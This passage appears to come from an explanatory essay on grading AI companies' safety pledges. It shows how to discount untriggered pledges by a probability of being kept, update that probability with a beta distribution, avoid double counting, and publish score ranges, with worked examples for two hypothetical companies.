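Exclusion in effect gives B 0.7 for a pledge whose quality is only 0.2. To produce that score, the keeping probability would have to be 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5, or 350 percent, which is impossible. B therefore gets more for a vague, untested pledge than it would get for keeping that pledge.

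The OECD and European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining many measures into one score, explains that dropping incomplete cases is safe only if the gaps are completely random. In its example of gaps that aren't random, households with high incomes are less likely to report them. Untriggered pledges have the same problem, because companies influence whether a trigger appears. The handbook warns that no statistical test can detect such a pattern, and that anyone who suspects one has to model it explicitly, using assumptions that will probably affect the result. The keeping probability is one such assumption, but readers can see it and dispute it.

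Reducing a pledge's weight because the grader is unsure about it is different from discounting the pledge. If the grader takes both pledges at face value but halves their weight to 0.15 and moves the other 0.15 to conduct, the scores become 0.645 for A and 0.625 for B. Both scores are higher than if each pledge were given a one-half probability of being kept, and B's increases more, although the grader has learned nothing new about either company.

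### Where the ranking flips

A leads at face value and B leads under zero credit, so at some keeping probability they must be level. Setting the two scores equal gives

0.42 + 0.27p = 0.49 + 0.06p

0.21p = 0.07

p = 1/3.

At that point both score 0.51. A reader who thinks companies like these would keep such pledges more than one time in three should put A first, and a more pessimistic reader should put B first. This threshold is easier to use than either score because the reader only has to judge whether the probability is above or below a third, not estimate it exactly.

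The companies may not be equally trustworthy. If the probability that A keeps its pledge is above 0.48, A leads even if B is certain to keep its own. If that probability is below 0.26, B leads even if B is certain to break its pledge. Between those figures, the leader depends on both companies' probabilities. The grader should therefore spend most of the available time on A's record, since B has promised too little for its sincerity to matter much.

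The tipping point also depends on the weights. If the pledge has a weight of w and conduct has the rest, the companies are level when

p = (1 − w) ÷ 7w.

If the pledge has a weight of 0.2, A leads only if its probability of keeping the pledge is above 0.57. If the weight is below 1/8, A can't lead even if it is certain to keep the pledge. The OECD describes weights as essentially value judgements, so a grader can't prove that 0.3 is right but can show readers the results at 0.1 and 0.5.

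Adding the parts of a score lets a company make up for poor conduct with a good pledge. The OECD discusses multiplying them instead, with the weights as powers, which makes a very low score on one part harder to offset. For A and B, multiplying would remove the tipping point, because a shared keeping probability would reduce both scores by the same proportion and A would stay ahead at any probability above zero. If the probability were zero, both companies would score zero, however well they behaved. That is a good reason to add the parts when one of them may be zero, but a grader should say that the ranking depends on the choice to add them.

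### Estimating the probability from a few cases

Suppose a grader finds four earlier pledges comparable to A's, of which companies kept three. A cautious grader would start with a rough estimate of how likely A is to keep its pledge, then adjust it based on that record. Using the fraction kept, 3/4, as the estimate is less cautious, because the same method would give a 100% chance after one kept pledge out of one.

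The beta distribution is a convenient way to do this. It describes how plausible the grader finds each possible keeping probability between 0 and 1, and two numbers, a and b, set its shape. The plausibility of a value p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1),

and the average is a ÷ (a + b). With Beta(1,1), every value is equally plausible. With Beta(2,2), the average is still one half, but values near the middle are more plausible than values near 0 or 1. Larger numbers represent a firmer opinion.

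To update the opinion, the grader adds the number of kept pledges to a and the number of broken ones to b. This works because a company with keeping probability p would produce three kept pledges and one broken one with a chance proportional to p³ × (1 − p). Multiplying that by the starting opinion of p × (1 − p) gives p⁴ × (1 − p)², which is Beta(5,3). The new average is

5 ÷ (5 + 3) = 5/8, or 0.625.

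A now scores 0.59 and B 0.53. But the estimate is very loose. On these assumptions, there is a 90 percent chance that the true keeping probability lies between about 0.34 and 0.87.

The starting opinion, which statisticians call the prior, also matters a lot when there are only four cases. The table applies the same record to five priors.

| Prior | Average before | Average after 3 of 4 kept | Company A | Company B |
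|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8,2), trusting | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Beta(1,1), no opinion | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Beta(2,2), mild | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Beta(2,8), sceptical | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Beta(1,9), very sceptical | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

After seeing the same evidence, the most trusting and most sceptical graders still differ by half the scale, and they rank the companies differently. With 30 kept pledges out of 40, their estimates would be 0.76 and 0.62 and both would rank A first, but nobody has 40 comparable cases. A grader who accepts Karnofsky's view that no leading company would pause alone has reason to choose a prior near the bottom of the table, so the choice of prior belongs in the main text.

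"Comparable" also covers a lot. A company that has kept three inexpensive promises and withdrawn an expensive one has kept three out of four, but the three say very little about a pause. One remedy is to count each inexpensive promise as a fraction of a case. If each counts as a tenth and the withdrawn pause pledge counts in full, Beta(2,2) becomes Beta(2.3, 3) and the estimate falls from 0.625 to

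2.3 ÷ 5.3 ≈ 0.43.

The tenth is a guess, but a grader who counts every promise equally is guessing too, and probably guessing worse.

### Why quiet years should not raise the estimate

Sincere and bluffing companies look alike until a model meets the trigger, so a year in which no model meets it should not change the estimated probability that a company will keep its pledge. A grader who counted each such year as a kept pledge would move from Beta(2,2) to Beta(8,2) in six years, raising the estimate from 50 to 80 percent without any evidence.

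A long quiet period can even be mildly bad news. Suppose a grader thinks it equally likely that a company is sincere or bluffing. Bluffing companies set higher thresholds and test less, so 90 percent of them would report no trigger over two years, against 60 percent of sincere ones. After two quiet years the chance that the company is sincere falls to

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.90) = 40 percent.

A grader who has already marked the company down for its high threshold or weak tests shouldn't deduct for them again here.

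Surviving pressure is different, because a bluffing company would be more likely to give way. A competitor might release a similar model without safeguards, for instance, or the company's own tests might show that its next model will probably reach the threshold. If 90 percent of sincere companies would leave their pledge intact in that situation and only 40 percent of bluffing ones would, then a pledge that survives raises the chance of sincerity from 50 percent to

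0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.40) ≈ 69 percent.

If sincere companies keep such pledges 90 percent of the time and bluffing ones 10 percent, the probability that a company keeps its pledge rises from 0.50 to about 0.65.

The grader should be able to identify the pressure and when it occurred, and show that the company had a real chance to weaken the pledge and didn't. A routine revision that leaves the clause unchanged is weak evidence of sincerity. If 85 percent of bluffing companies would also have left it unchanged, the chance of sincerity rises only from 50 to 51 percent. The grader also has to compare the full text of each version, since a company may keep the famous sentence but change the threshold it depends on.

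### Counting the same evidence twice

Vague wording can easily reduce a score twice. Suppose a grader follows SaferAI in marking down discretionary wording, and cuts a pledge's quality from 0.8 to 0.4 because the company says only that it "may" act. If the grader also thinks that a company that writes "may" probably won't act, and cuts the keeping probability from 0.6 to 0.3, the credit falls by three-quarters, from 0.48 to 0.12.

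If the grader applies the definitions strictly, quality depends on the least the text requires, and the keeping probability is the chance that the company would do that much. A company that says it "may" shut down a dangerous system can keep its word by leaving the system on. The pledge therefore has a keeping probability close to 1 and a quality close to 0, so it rightly earns almost no credit. Similarly, if an exit clause releases the company in half the situations where a model would meet the trigger, the grader can halve the quality, but shouldn't then count the company's use of the clause as a broken promise.

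Signs of sincerity can overlap too. Suppose a company has a safety officer, a policy for whistleblowers and an outside reviewer, and that each is twice as likely at a company that would keep its pledge as at one that wouldn't. Starting from even odds, a grader who treats the three as independent gets

2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89 percent.

But one careful chief executive may have been responsible for all three signs. In that case, together they provide little more evidence than one sign would, and the odds are closer to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. That executive's departure could also undo all three.

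The OECD handbook describes a similar problem with weights. If two indicators measure the same thing, it gets the weight of both. But the handbook warns against reducing weights just because two indicators move together. In an index of countries' readiness for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they might measure different things. A grader has to ask what each sign adds. An outside reviewer can discover a broken promise that a safety officer would conceal, so those two overlap less than a pair of internal committees that report to the same person.

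The record of past promises also has this problem, because the beta calculation treats each pledge as a separate test. Four promises that one company kept or broke in a single year, under the same leaders and market conditions, are closer to one or two tests than to four.

### Experts who disagree

Suppose one expert puts the keeping probability at 0.1 and another at 0.9. The first expert's figure gives A 0.45 and B 0.50, which puts B ahead, while the second's gives A 0.66 and B 0.54, which puts A ahead. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.5, which produces scores of 0.555 for A and 0.52 for B and puts A ahead. Neither expert holds the moderate opinion that the average represents, and the average hides their disagreement about who should come first.

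Stelling and colleagues had several researchers review every score until few disagreements remained. This is sensible for judging what a document contains, because a reader who disagrees may have missed a clause. It is riskier for forecasts, because two people who know the same facts can reasonably disagree about whether a board would give up $1 billion. If they talk until they agree, readers lose the best available sign of how uncertain the forecast is. A grader should collect the experts' estimates separately and publish them all, anonymously if necessary. For A and B, the most useful summary would be how many experts put the probability above one third.

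The OECD treats the choice of expert as one more source of uncertainty. To test an index of countries' technological achievement, its researchers recalculated the ranking many times, varying the method of combining indicators, the weights, whether to leave an indicator out, and which of 20 experts had set the weights. On average, the 23 countries moved almost three places from their original ranks. The researchers concluded that if these variations reflected real disagreement among experts, the index was not a robust measure.

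In a second test, on 72 countries, they fixed the method of combining indicators and also varied how they filled gaps in the data, either estimating the missing figure or entering zero. The way they filled gaps made very little difference, even though one of the estimates was unrealistic. The weights, the omitted indicators and the choice of expert mattered much more. The results may differ for AI scorecards, since one untested pledge can carry a lot of weight and there are few companies to rank. But a grader who varies only the keeping probability could miss the choice that matters most.

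### Publishing a range

The handbook quotes the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, who called filling in missing data "both seductive and dangerous" because the user comes to believe the data are complete. A single discounted score carries this danger because Company A's 0.589 looks like a measurement, even though the keeping probability behind it came from four cases and a guess.

The simplest protection is to print the scores for zero credit and face value on either side of the estimate.

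| | Zero credit | Estimate, p = 5/8 | Face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Company B | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The ranges show that much more of A's score depends on an untested promise. The grader should add that A leads only if the keeping probability is above one third, because the ranges overlap and don't show that.

Climate researchers have used a similar approach for governments' promises to reach net-zero emissions. Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, asked whether each target was legally binding, whether a credible plan supported it, and whether current policies would already reduce emissions over the next decade. They then gave each target higher, lower or much lower confidence and projected global warming under increasingly generous assumptions:

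| What the projection counts | Median warming |
|---|---|
| Current policies only | 2.6°C in 2100 |
| Plus higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C in 2100 |
| Plus lower-confidence targets | 2.0°C |
| Plus much-lower-confidence targets | 1.9°C |
| All net-zero targets and all pledges for 2030 | 1.7°C at its peak |

About 90 percent of the targets fell into the two lower groups. The table shows that the optimism comes from targets the researchers did not much trust, since adding them produces the largest single improvement. The researchers showed this without giving any target a probability. A grader who doubts that anyone can estimate how likely a pledge is to be kept could likewise sort AI companies' pledges into three groups and add one group at a time.

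The drawback is that a trusted pledge then gets full credit and any other pledge gets none. The third question is also harder to adapt, because a country on its way to net zero should have falling emissions, while a company whose pledge hasn't been triggered can show at most that it is ready to keep it. And Rogelj and colleagues could express every promise in degrees of warming, but AI scorecards have no common unit.

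Whichever method a grader chooses, the scorecard should show each pledge's quality score, the probability that the company will keep the pledge, the prior, the cases that moved it and the weight given to each. This much detail is feasible, since SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 of its scores, with supporting quotations. The final score needs at most two decimal places, and the evidence often supports fewer.

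### When credit expires

A quality score applies only to the text that was scored. For example, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's policy on halting 50 percent, but the company has since withdrawn that pledge, so the score doesn't belong in a current scorecard.

To prevent such mistakes, a grader can tie each pledge's credit to a version number, so that it expires when the company publishes a new version. Until someone has read the new text, the grader should mark the old estimate as expired and show only the range, leaving face value blank if the company might have promised more. If the clause and everything it depends on are unchanged, the grader can restore the quality score the same day. SaferAI's researchers rescored xAI and Google DeepMind when those companies revised their frameworks during the study, and rechecked the other companies' scores for consistency.

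Suppose A rewrites its pledge and the quality falls from 0.9 to 0.5, with nothing in the new version to make up for the lost protection. The grader also adds the old pledge to A's record as one that A did not keep, so Beta(5,3) becomes Beta(5,4) and A's keeping probability falls from 0.625 to 5/9. A's score is now

0.42 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 5/9 ≈ 0.50,

down from 0.59 and below B's 0.53. This doesn't count the same thing twice, because the new text promises less and the company has also shown that it will withdraw a promise. If A had replaced the pledge with an equally protective one, neither deduction would apply. Without that exception, companies would have a reason never to correct a bad threshold.

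### Rescoring when a trigger is met

Once a model meets the trigger, the grader replaces the keeping probability with the share of the promised response that the company carried out. If A does everything it promised, its score rises from 0.59 to 0.69. If it does half, its score falls to 0.555, and if it does nothing, to 0.42.

The company may need time to respond after a pledge's trigger is met, so the grader should keep the forecast, marked "due", until the pledge's deadline. If the pledge has no deadline, the grader should set and publish one in advance. Otherwise a company could declare the trigger met and keep its forecast credit indefinitely without acting. If outsiders and the company disagree about whether a model has met the trigger, the scorecard can show the score under each reading.

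The outcome also changes the estimates for the company's other comparable untriggered pledges. If A keeps this one, Beta(5,3) becomes Beta(6,3), and the estimate for the next similar pledge rises from 0.63 to 0.67. If A breaks it, the estimate falls to 0.56.

Graders should also keep their old forecasts, because they can only check the discounts by comparing the forecasts with outcomes. If a grader gives many pledges about a 0.6 probability of being kept, and the forecasts are good, companies should eventually keep about six in ten of them. Few pledges come due, so a grader with one scorecard might wait many years for a fair test. Graders of several scorecards could pool their forecasts if they published them in the same form. They would have to include the pledges that companies withdrew, or the forecasts would look too pessimistic.
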